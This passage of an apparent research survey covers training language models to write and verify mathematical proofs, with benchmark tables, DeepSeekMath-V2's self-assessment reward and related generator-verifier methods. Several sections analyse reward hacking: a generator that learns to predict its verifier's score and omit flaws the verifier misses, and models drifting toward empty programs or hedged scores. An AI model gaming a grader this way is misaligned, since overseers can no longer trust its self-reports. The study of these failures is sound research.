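| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
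| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5-xhigh's true negative rate falls by 18 points when the score also depends on its reasons for rejecting a proof. The average fall across all 11 models is 12.3 points. Even the lower score is generous, because a correct rejection for the wrong reason still earns 0.5. GPT-5.5-xhigh earned an average of 0.75 for each correct rejection. It could have got this by always finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones, or by finding every error in half of these proofs and citing only wrong ones in the other half. The share of flawed proofs that it rejected for the right reason could therefore be between about 37% and 73%.

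Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b accept almost every correct proof but also more than 60% of the flawed ones. Claude's reasons for rejecting a flawed proof usually match the expert's, since requiring a match lowers its true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed proofs rejected, by only 3 points. It may be catching only the clearest errors. *AdvancedMathBench* ranks models by the harmonic mean of TNR and the true positive rate, the share of correct proofs accepted, so a model that accepts everything scores 0. When the reasons must also match, DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes first with 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5-xhigh with 64.9.

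*Checking the Checkers* reports that model-based verifiers commonly, but not always, tend to accept answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of flawed answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

The proofs in VerifierBench are harder to judge than a typical sample, because its developers kept those that another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged inconsistently. Its labels are also strict, since a proof with only a small, fixable slip counts as flawed. The scores date from July 2026, so they don't cover later models.

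Comparing a critique with an expert's full analysis takes a lot of work, and some tests check only where the error is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes one such test on research papers. A verifier gets credit if the error it reports lies within the theorem or proof known to be faulty. This is easier to score but, like *LeanPRM*'s step labels, doesn't check whether the verifier's reason is correct.

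### Errors that models make and errors that they miss

*AdvancedMathBench* also includes ProverBench, a proof-writing test with 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its developers classified the errors in two models' failed proofs and in the flawed proofs that the same models accepted when acting as verifiers.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5-xhigh, own proofs | GPT-5.5-xhigh, missed | Intern-S2-Preview-35B, own proofs | Intern-S2-Preview-35B, missed |
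|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal or misread problem | 43.6% | 9.8% | 27.1% | 13.5% |
| Unsupported assumption | 12.8% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Faulty reasoning | 27.7% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 60.6% |
| Incomplete or badly referenced argument | 2.1% | 22.3% | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Number of proofs | 94 | 112 | 177 | 251 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh's own proofs most often fail because it pursues the wrong goal, such as by trying to disprove a true statement. As a verifier, it mostly misses faulty reasoning, especially steps asserted without justification, which account for 46% of the flawed proofs it accepted. *AdvancedMathBench* concludes that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it in someone else's.

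This is plausible, but the table can't show which errors are hardest for a verifier to spot. Many models wrote the proofs in VerifierBench, and if two-thirds of their errors were faulty reasoning, a verifier that missed errors at random would produce the same pattern. Identifying a particular weakness would require knowing what share of each type of error the verifier missed.

GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 correct proofs, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17. In 94 of the 95 cases, GPT-5.5-xhigh was too strict, for example objecting to a routine step that mathematicians normally leave out.

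Better provers tend to be better at rejecting flawed proofs. On 31 doctoral-level problems used in both tests, the rank correlation between the 11 models' proof-writing scores and their TNRs with reasons was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation with TPR was −0.49, so stronger provers also tended to reject more correct proofs. As a result, proof-writing scores correlated only weakly (0.21) with the combined score. These correlations are rough because they come from only 11 models and 91 proofs.

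### Test results for other proofs

ProverBench scores proofs with the project's trained verifier, which judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are positive. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier accepted 79.4% of correct proofs and rejected 85.0% of incorrect ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. But the verifier's training data included other proofs of ProverBench problems, so it may be less accurate on new problems.

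With a TNR of 85%, the verifier would accept 15% of flawed proofs, so a model that never wrote a correct proof would still score 15% on ProverBench. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2% on the doctoral problems. The verifier must therefore reject a much larger share of this model's flawed proofs than of the 94 test proofs, probably because the developers chose test proofs that were hard to judge. The TPR may differ too, so the published rates can't be used to correct the ProverBench scores.

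It is therefore safest to test a verifier on a sample of the proofs it will judge. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes such a test for a system that also rejects a proof after a single objection. An expert labels 600 responses and records the first serious error in each flawed one, and another expert settles disagreements with an independent review. The protocol samples responses with exactly one objection separately, because a single mistaken verdict would be enough to reject a correct proof, and then reweights the results to estimate the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

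A small test set gives only a rough estimate of how well a verifier works. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge on 17 proofs in which reviewers of machine learning papers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The judge gave a flawed proof a higher severity score than a correct one with probability 0.81. That is clearly better than chance, but with only 30 proofs, the true figure could be as low as about 0.65.

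## Training one model to prove and to assess its own proof

In the simplest version of Shao and colleagues' method, DeepSeekMath-V2's generator receives the verifier's score for the proof as its reward.

Shao and colleagues also wanted the generator to check its own work, but when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could still improve a proof after reading an outside critique.

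This may be partly because the reward depends only on the proof. A response earns the same reward whether its assessment identifies an error or endorses the proof, so training does nothing to make the assessment more accurate. The order may also matter, because the model writes the assessment right after arguing for the proof, and each new token depends on that argument. Shao and colleagues did not test either explanation, but the reward they designed addresses the first.

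### Paying for an accurate self-assessment

Under the new reward, the generator has to end each response with a self-assessment, which consists of a critique and a score in the verifier's format and under the verifier's rubric. The prompt includes that rubric. The instructions are to fix as many problems as possible, report any that remain, and give a score of 1 only after failing to find any. They also include a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

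The penalty comes through the reward. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the generator's score for its own proof, and *m* the grade for the critique in the self-assessment, which is again 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right) m\,\right].$$

The format term is 1 if both parts of the response have the required form and 0 otherwise. The verifier supplies both *s* and *m* because it was also trained to grade critiques. This table gives the reward for every combination of scores when the critique gets the full grade (*m* = 1).

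| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 0 | Generator gives itself 0.5 | Generator gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it scores the proof as worthless, and 0 if it scores it as perfect. For a half-credit proof, the reward is 0.62 if the generator scores it as half-credit and 0.50 if it scores it as perfect. The generator receives a reward of 1 only if the proof is correct and it scores the proof as correct.

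It is realistic to assume a full critique grade for a false claim of perfection, because a critique that lists no errors normally gets a 1. The penalty for such a claim therefore has to come from the score term alone. An admission of errors earns the full amount only if those errors are real, so a generator that correctly gives its worthless proof a 0 but invents the reason gets nothing.

The weights ensure that a better proof always receives a higher reward than a worse one, however accurately the generator assesses each. Raising the proof's score by one level adds 0.38, while the self-assessment adds at most 0.24. With equal weights of 0.5, a worthless proof correctly assessed as worthless would have received 0.50, the same as a half-credit proof assessed as perfect. This would have weakened the incentive to attempt a difficult repair. Shao and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.76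 and 0.24, and other weights would also guarantee better proofs a higher reward.

The self-assessment also gives GRPO a training signal on problems that the generator cannot yet solve. Suppose the generator writes eight worthless proofs of a very hard statement. If only the proof counted, every reward would be 0 and the generator would learn nothing from the problem. With the combined reward, if the generator reports the failure and identifies a real error in two of the eight responses, those two earn 0.24 each. The average is then 0.06, and training makes such reports more likely. The generator gets better at recognizing when its proof has failed, though it doesn't learn how to prove the statement.

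### Honest by the verifier's standard

The verifier assigns the scores in the left-hand column of the table, so a flawed proof that it wrongly passes also belongs in the bottom row. If the generator rates such a proof as perfect, it earns 1, as it would for a sound proof.

An honest self-assessment can lower the generator's reward. The short proof that *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* ≥ 2, for example, deserves 0.5 because it never mentions that *ab* is positive. Suppose the verifier overlooks this and gives the proof 1. A generator that also overlooks the omission earns 1, while one that points it out and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, even though its assessment is the accurate one. Over many cases like this, training would teach the generator to stop mentioning such omissions.

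Suppose the generator has detected a fatal flaw in its proof, but the verifier catches flaws of this kind only 30% of the time, scoring the proof 0 when it catches the flaw and 1 when it misses it. If the generator rates its proof 1, its reward is 1 when the verifier misses the flaw and 0 when it catches it, an average of 0.70. If the generator reports the flaw and rates its proof 0, its reward is 0.76 when the verifier misses the flaw and 0.24 when it catches it, an average of about 0.60. Reporting the flaw earns a higher average reward only if the verifier would catch it more than half the time. The generator therefore does best by predicting the verifier's score, which matches an honest assessment only when the verifier is right.

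The same thing happens when the verifier is too harsh. If it gives a correct proof 0.5 because of an invented error, a generator that rightly calls its proof correct earns 0.50. A generator that gives itself 0.5 and reports the same invented error earns 0.62, provided that the grading of its critique also accepts the error. This is quite possible, since the same model scores the proof and grades the critique.

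So the warning that "we will know" holds only for errors that the verifier can find. Evidence that the generator is honest by an outside standard would have to come from people. Experts marked its answers to contest problems, and Shao and colleagues report that when the generator failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the genuine issues in its proof, but they give no count.

### From verifier to generator and back

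In each round of training, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then used a copy of its weights as the starting point for training the generator to write proofs. The generator therefore starts with the verifier's ability to judge proofs, so the prompt's remark that it can already rate its own solution is literally true.

From the second round on, the verifier's training in turn started from a model that could both write and assess proofs. Shao and colleagues made this model by rejection fine-tuning, which generally means sampling many responses, discarding the poor ones and training a model to imitate the rest. They ended with a single generator that could also act as verifier in separate passes. This avoids training a second large model, and practice at either task can improve the other. It also means that the model that assigns rewards and the model trained on them start with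 almost the same knowledge and the same gaps.

The verifier needs new training data in each round because the generator's errors become harder to find as it improves. Its early proofs contained errors that the verifier could find in one reading, but later ones contain subtler errors that a single critique may miss. The verifier could learn the most from these later proofs, but they also take experts the longest to mark.

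Shao and colleagues first had the verifier write several critiques of each proof, so that the experts could start from a list of possible errors. They then noticed that much of the experts' work was deciding whether a reported error was real. A model trained in meta-verification could already do this, so they automated the labelling.

### How the automatic labels work

The procedure has three steps:

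1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. Each critique that gives the proof 0 or 0.5 goes through *m* rounds of meta-verification. The critique counts as confirmed if a majority of these checks accept its objections.
3. The label depends on the critiques that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are confirmed, the proof gets that lowest score as its label. If no critique at all has a confirmed objection, the label is 1. In every other case, the proof is left out or goes to an expert.

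Shao and colleagues do not give the values of *n*, *m* and *k*. The example below shows how the rule would label five invented proofs, assuming eight critiques of each proof, five checks of each objecting critique, and a requirement of two confirmed critiques.

| Proof | Scores from the eight critiques | Checks that accept the objections | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six give 1, two give 0 | 5 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 0 |
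| B | Seven give 1, one gives 0 | 4 of 5 | None |
| C | Six give 1, two give 0.5 | 1 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 1 |
| D | Four give 1, three give 0.5, one gives 0 | 5, 4 and 4 of 5 for the 0.5s, 1 of 5 for the 0 | None |
| E | All eight give 1 | No objections to check | 1 |

Proof A shows why the labels can be better than the verifier that produces them. Six of its eight critiques found nothing wrong, so a majority vote would have accepted the proof. The rule labels it 0 because two critiques found a fatal error and the checks confirmed both. In the next round, the verifier gets no reward for accepting this proof, which pushes it to find the error on every reading instead of one in four.

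The checks also protect against invented errors. Two critiques objected to Proof C, but most checks rejected their objections, so a proof that may well be sound avoids a bad label.

The results for proofs B and D are less satisfactory. Proof B has an error that one critique found and four of five checks accepted, but it gets no label because no second critique found the error. The verifier needs examples like this, with errors that only one reading in eight catches. Proof D has three confirmed objections to minor errors, but a single far-fetched claim of a fatal error makes 0 the lowest score. Because a majority of checks didn't support that claim, the rule can't assign 0, and it can't fall back on 0.5 either. The procedure avoids many doubtful labels this way, but it also loses some of the hardest proofs.

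### A label of "correct" without a confirmed error

A proof gets a label of 0 or 0.5 when the checks accept at least one specific objection to it. It gets a label of 1 when no critique objects or the checks reject every objection. A flawed proof can therefore get a label of 1 if every critique misses the error, or if a critique finds it and the checks wrongly reject the objection.

How reliable the label is depends on the chance that a single critique finds the error. Suppose this chance is 20%, the checks are always correct, and the other numbers are those in the table. Then about half the time, two or more of the eight critiques find the error, and the proof gets a bad label. About a third of the time, exactly one critique finds it, and the proof gets no label. In the remaining sixth of cases, no critique finds it, and the flawed proof gets a label of 1.

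If 90 of 100 proofs are flawed and the 10 correct ones all get a label of 1, about 15 of the 25 proofs labelled correct would be flawed.

In this example, using 32 critiques instead of eight lowers the chance that all of them miss the error to below 0.1% and almost eliminates the false labels. But if each critique has only a 1% chance of finding the error, all 32 miss it 72% of the time, and about 65 of the 90 flawed proofs are labeled 1. Adding critiques doesn't help if the verifier never detects this kind of error.

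Strong models can unanimously accept a false proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an olympiad system built from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model. The system accepted a false proof that a certain value of some quantity was the best possible. The proof relied on an invalid step about swapping columns, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Each of the three versions judged the proof eight times, and all 24 judgements gave it full marks. A labelling rule based on these judgements would have recorded the proof as correct, and meta-verification would have had no objection to examine.

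An independent panel of models gave full marks to all but two of the 25 proofs that the system accepted. This proof was one of the two, and the other lost one point out of seven for a formality. Acceptance by many passes was thus a good sign in most cases, but Moshkov and colleagues define "accepted" as passing their own verifiers and add that it does not by itself imply correctness.

A wrong label does more harm in DeepSeek's cycle than in a single competition entry because it becomes training data. As with an expert's mistaken label, the next verifier loses reward for finding the error that the label missed. Any small ability it had to notice this kind of error then tends to disappear, so the rewards it gives the generator do even less to discourage the error.

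Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agree well with experts, but this does not show how common such mistakes are. The useful figure would be how often experts find an error in proofs labelled 1, separately for easy and hard problems, since the only evidence for that label is that the procedure found no error.

### Single attempts, marked by DeepSeek's verifier

Shao and colleagues first tested the finished generator without any refinement. They used 91 problems of their own, at about the level of the Chinese national high-school league, and sampled eight proofs of each problem from DeepSeekMath-V2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's own final verifier graded each proof by majority vote over eight critiques, and the comparison includes no human grades. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from the chart in their paper.

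| Topic | Problems | DeepSeekMath-V2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 13 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Geometry | 24 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Number theory | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Combinatorics | 24 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Inequalities | 11 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The averages, weighted by the number of problems, are 0.53 for DeepSeekMath-V2, 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2's lead is largest in geometry and small in algebra, where GPT-5 is 0.06 behind.

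It is unclear how much of this lead reflects better mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this verifier or its predecessors under the same rubric, and the other two models were not. The rubric also has unusual requirements, such as proving any result cited from a paper, so a proof that a contest judge would accept could lose half its credit for an omission that DeepSeekMath-V2 has learned to avoid. Any error that the verifier misses would help the model that makes it most often, which is most likely DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained on this verifier's rewards. The comparison does show that training raised the verifier's scores, as intended. The expert marks for the contest results, which used far more compute, suggest that the model's mathematics improved too.

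### Revising with its own critique

DeepSeekMath-V2 cannot always solve a hard olympiad problem within its limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt. Shao and colleagues found that it often identified its proof as invalid but had no tokens left to fix it. They therefore gave the generator its previous output, including the self-assessment, and prompted it to try again. This repeats until the generator gives its own proof a perfect score or reaches the maximum number of attempts.

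The test used the 31 problems on the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate threads of up to eight attempts. Their final verifier again graded the proofs, this time by a majority vote over 32 critiques. They report the average score of the threads' final proofs and the score of the proof that the generator itself had rated highest across the 32 threads. They call the average Pass@1, although it includes half-credits.

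| | One attempt per thread | Up to eight attempts per thread |
|---|---|---|
| Average final proof | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Best of 32 by the generator's own score | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Self-assessment seems to help both in choosing among proofs and in revising them. Choosing among 32 first attempts by the generator's own score raised the result from 0.15 to 0.26. Choosing at random would have left it at 0.15, so the generator's scores must help predict which proofs the verifier will score highly. Revision in a single thread of up to eight attempts averaged 0.27, slightly more than the best of 32 first attempts, with at most a quarter as many attempts.

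The results do not separate the effect of the critique from the effect of trying again. A thread with eight attempts has eight chances to succeed, and the generator might have improved somewhat if its prompt had said only that the last proof was wrong. Wu and Raghunathan tested for this in their experiments by replacing the critique with a fixed sentence. DeepSeek's test does not include such a comparison, nor does it compare self-assessment with critiques from a separate verifier.

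Overconfidence is also harmful because of the stopping rule. If the generator wrongly gives its first attempt a perfect score, the thread ends with the error uncorrected. The reward was meant to prevent this, and the rise from 0.15 to 0.27 suggests that many threads did continue after a failed attempt. But if neither the generator nor the verifier detects an error, the loop stops early and the verifier marks the proof as correct, so the failure appears in the chart as a success.

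### Whether the self-assessment term is needed

Shao and colleagues did not train a second generator without the 0.24 self-assessment term, so the benefit of rewarding self-assessment remains unmeasured. DeepSeek kept the approach. In its report on the V3.2 models, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, DeepSeek states that the experimental V3.2-Speciale used the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 to improve its proofs.

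Moshkov and colleagues largely followed DeepSeek's reward when they trained one version of Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but they set the weights to 1 for the proof and 0 for the self-assessment. They trained it on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts, with V3.2-Speciale as the judge.

They then tested the trained and original models on 30 olympiad-level problems, with each model writing, judging and revising its own proofs for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the final proofs, so the grades did not come from the developer's own verifier. The original model scored 162 points out of 210 and the trained one 180, so rewarding the proof alone was evidently enough to produce a better system.

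The Nemotron system, though, judges each proof in separate passes and doesn't depend on a verdict written at the end of the proof. DeepSeek's refinement test uses such a verdict to guide the next attempt and to decide when to stop, so a generator trained with no reward for self-assessment might do much worse there. Moshkov and colleagues did not try the 0.24 term on their own model, and no one has yet published a comparison of the same generator trained with and without it.

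## Other ways to train generator and verifier together

DeepSeekMath-V2's generator learns from its verifier's scores because proofs have no answer key. Most other research on training a generator and a verifier together uses problems with known answers. The methods differ in whether one model does both jobs, what the verifier is rewarded for, and whether the generator receives the verifier's critiques.

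### Two models in alternation

*RL Tango* (2025) trains two separate models. The generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The developers first fine-tuned the generator to write its solutions in marked steps and gave the verifier 40 warm-up updates. They then repeated the following cycle on a set of 455,000 problems with known answers:

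1. The generator writes five solutions to each problem. For each solution, the verifier comments on every step, labels it correct or incorrect, and gives a final verdict.
2. The generator earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. In a solution with *K* steps, it also earns 1/*K* for each step labelled correct and loses 1/*K* for each step labelled incorrect.
3. After three generator updates, the verifier gets one. It earns 1 if its verdict on the whole solution agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the format.

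Only the step labels affect the generator, which never reads the comments. The labels' weight starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001 during training, which the developers say reduces the risk of reward hacking. Most early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything, and the developers had to give the rarer correct solutions more weight.

No answer key covers the step labels, so a verifier with the right verdict earns the same reward however bad its comments are. In one printed example, the problem asks for how many integers *n* this expression is a real number, with logarithms to base 10:

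$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2)-(\log n)^2}{\log n-3}}.$$

The correct answer is 901, but the generator gives 1,000. The verifier rejects the solution and corrects the sign of the fraction on two intervals. But it also confuses a range of log *n* with a range of *n*, wrongly excludes *n* = 1, and arrives at 899. Its verdict still earns the full reward, while the generator loses 1/17 for a harmless step that the verifier misread.

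The step labels did improve with training, though. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a solution, and its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. *RL Tango*'s verifier scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The verifier was trained without labelled steps, so a reward for verdicts alone can teach some step-by-step checking.

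The generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 updates, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained by GRPO on final answers alone. On AIME 2025 its score rose from 10% to 20%, but AIME has only 30 problems, so it solved six instead of three. On the 500 MATH problems, it matched GRPO's 200-update score after 60 updates. The saving in compute must be smaller than the saving in updates, because those 60 updates also required about 20 verifier updates and the warm-up, and the verifier had to write a critique of every solution.

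A simpler experiment tested whether both models need to keep learning. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models worked on joining the last letters of words, a task where a program can check every step. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below a generator trained without a verifier. The frozen verifier did harm because its wrong step labels were part of the generator's reward. With a frozen generator, the verifier soon stopped improving. Both models did best when they trained together.

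### One model for both jobs

A reinforcement learning run on problems with known answers produces many solutions already marked right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them to teach the same model to verify. Their method, RL^V, adds a second term to the usual objective:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}.$$

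The first term of RL^V's objective rewards correct answers. The second is GenRM's supervised training on one-word verdicts, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. GenRM also trained one model to both solve problems and verify solutions, but it taught problem-solving by imitation, whereas RL^V uses reinforcement learning. RL^V's verifier writes no critique for the generator to read, so verification training can affect the generator's solutions only through the shared weights.

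The verifier becomes useful when the model samples many solutions. In weighted voting, each solution counts toward its final answer with a weight equal to the verifier's probability of "Yes". Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with 0.8 and 0.9. An ordinary vote picks 12, while the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.6.

Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH dataset. With 512 solutions per problem, RL^V was 4% more accurate on the 500 MATH test problems than the same reinforcement learning without the second term, and it used samples up to 32 times more efficiently. On graduate-level physics questions, the gain was more than 10%. The baseline model answered the same yes-or-no question without being trained to, so these gains show the value of training a verifier but not whether it has to share weights with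 the generator. A separate verifier trained on the same solutions was about as accurate, so the main benefit of sharing is having only one model to store and run.

Sharing weights can also make the generator worse. With GRPO, raising λ increased the verifier's accuracy from about 50%, which is chance on a balanced test, to about 80%, but the share of problems solved in one attempt fell from about 54% to 35%. The trade-off was much milder with Leave-One-Out PPO, an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average of the others. Solving was then best at a λ of about 1, where verification was also strong.

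Another risk is that a single model can make verification easier by generating worse solutions. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to score them in pairs, using test cases as the answer key. They warn that if both programs in a pair are wrong, the model may drift towards writing empty programs, which are easy to reject and so earn a high verification reward. They therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

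The verifier could also learn to score everything 0.5, much as partial credit can push DeepSeek's verifier towards the middle score. Singh and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth. In both cases the rewards came from real test results, so basing rewards on correct results does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

### Does learning to verify improve solving?

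Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this by training models only to verify. In each round, the current model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program checked them against the answer key. The researchers discarded malformed answers and any problem on which every attempt failed, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of problems. The model judged these answers and was rewarded for correct verdicts, but not for solving problems.

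They compared this with ordinary training on final answers, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both kinds of training used GRPO for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of math problems with known answers. The solving figures below are averages over six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The verification figures show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

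| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Verifying, untrained | Verifying, trained to solve | Verifying, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also used far fewer tokens, only about a quarter as many for the 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues think this model had become better at noticing when a solution was going wrong and so spent less effort on unnecessary checks. When they gave the models partial solutions with planted mistakes, the one trained to verify recovered most often.

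They also conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at verifying solutions. This is consistent with the results for the two smaller models, but training the largest model to solve problems raised its verification accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from verification training.

For the smallest model at least, ordinary training was easy to match because it barely improved accuracy when the model took a majority vote over many solutions. Across the four benchmarks Chen and colleagues report, this accuracy averaged 23.1% before any training, 23.4% after training to solve and 25.1% after training to verify. However, voting can hide improvements in single attempts. The largest model did worse on some of the harder tests after training to verify than after training to solve, scoring 11.7% rather than 18.1% on AIME 2025.

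How much learning to verify helps a model solve problems may also depend on the kind of task. Going by the paper's notation, the model receives the problem and a proposed answer without the reasoning that led to it. It would then have to solve the problem itself to judge the answer, so verification training would include a lot of practice at solving. A proof already includes the argument, so training a model to judge proofs might do less to improve its ability to write them.

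Chen and colleagues got the best average results for the smallest and largest models by alternating between training to solve problems and training to verify solutions. With alternating, the three models averaged 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, gains of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points over training only to solve. For the 3-billion-parameter model, verification training alone did just as well. Mixing both tasks in every update gave lower averages than alternating for all three models. Alternating takes extra computation, and the researchers did not test larger models.

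Singh and colleagues also found a benefit from joint training when they kept the number of responses equal. During training, their baseline wrote eight programs per problem, while the joint model wrote four programs and four verifications. The joint model's single-attempt solve rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher on three programming benchmarks.

In the same work, verification training on the model's current programs also gave better results than training on programs collected beforehand. *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which rewards one model for solving and verifying together, likewise reports that self-verification accuracy dropped significantly when the solutions it judged were not freshly generated. These results support DeepSeek's practice of retraining its verifier in each round.

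### Revising with a frozen verifier's critiques

Unlike the methods above, Wu and Raghunathan's verifier-in-the-loop training puts critiques into the generator's input during training. The critiques come from the verifier they had already trained to imitate a teacher with access to reference solutions. They freeze this verifier and train only the generator, which writes a solution and revises it in the same refinement loop as in their earlier tests. The reward depends only on whether the last solution's answer matches the true one, which a program checks.

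A bad critique can lead the generator away from a correct solution, and a false acceptance can end the loop too early. In both cases the final answer is wrong and the generator gets no reward, so it gains nothing by getting the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

The generator was a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained on final answers until it stopped improving. Training in the loop raised its first-attempt success, before any critique, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same number of additional steps of ordinary training brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan describe the two runs as matched in compute as well, but equal steps may not mean equal compute, because an episode with revisions contains more text than a single solution.

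The improvement in first attempts is surprising because the generator could have learned to rely on the critiques. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from critiques teaches more general reasoning skills. The loop may also make hard problems more useful for training, because groups of attempts with no successes are useless. If 5% of first attempts at a problem succeed, only about a third of groups of eight contain a success. If revision raises the success rate to 15%, nearly three-quarters do.

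To measure how much the trained verifier contributed, Wu and Raghunathan also ran the loop with the generator writing its own critiques. In another comparison, they used no critiques and trained the generator to continue from the first half of a reference solution. The results are averaged over the hard and hardest problems.

| Additional training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
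| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from half a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Loop with the generator's own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Loop with the trained verifier's critiques | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator's own critiques produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. Most of this gain therefore came from practising revision with a reward for the correct answer, and a better verifier added little. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, with a 3.9-point lead, though part of that lead may come from its better critiques during the test.

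Training in the loop also taught the generator to use critiques. Before this training, sampling fresh solutions and letting the verifier choose among them worked better than spending the same compute on revisions, but afterwards revision worked better. Wu and Raghunathan explain that the generator had never learned to respond to feedback because its earlier training had rewarded only first attempts.

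### Rewards from the answer key and rewards from the verifier

The table compares these methods with DeepSeekMath-V2. In all the methods except DeepSeek's, a true answer or a test result anchors the reward.

| Method | Models | What the verifier learns to match | What rewards the generator | How the generator uses the verifier's output in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Two | The answer key | The answer key and the verifier's step labels | Step labels as rewards |
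| RL^V (Sareen and colleagues) | One | The answer key | The answer key | Not at all |
| Self-verification, alternating (Chen and colleagues) | One | The answer key | The answer key | Not at all |
| Pairwise verification (Singh and colleagues) | One | Test results | Test results | Not at all |
| Verifier in the loop (Wu and Raghunathan) | Two, one frozen | Nothing further at this stage | The answer key | Reads the critiques and revises |
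| DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao and colleagues) | One at the end | Expert scores, later automatic labels | The verifier's scores | Scores as rewards |

If a verifier accepts a solution with a wrong answer, verifier-in-the-loop training still gives the solution a reward of 0, so the mistake wastes one attempt. When the verifier's score is the reward, as in DeepSeek's method, the wrong solution gets full reward, which makes similar solutions more likely. *RL Tango* partly shares this problem because its reward includes the verifier's step labels, so it reduces their weight as training goes on.

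None of the answer-based rewards can be calculated for a problem that asks for a proof. A developer could ask for the angle sum of a 17-sided polygon instead of a proof of the general formula, but then the number 2,700 would earn the full reward even without a valid argument. Yang and colleagues note that attempts to give proof problems a checkable answer have been hard to scale and to extend to other areas of mathematics.

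Training with answer keys also gives the verifier the wrong standard for proofs, because *RL Tango* and RL^V would both train it to accept the hexagon solution. The ProcessBench result suggests that the verifier may still learn to find errors.

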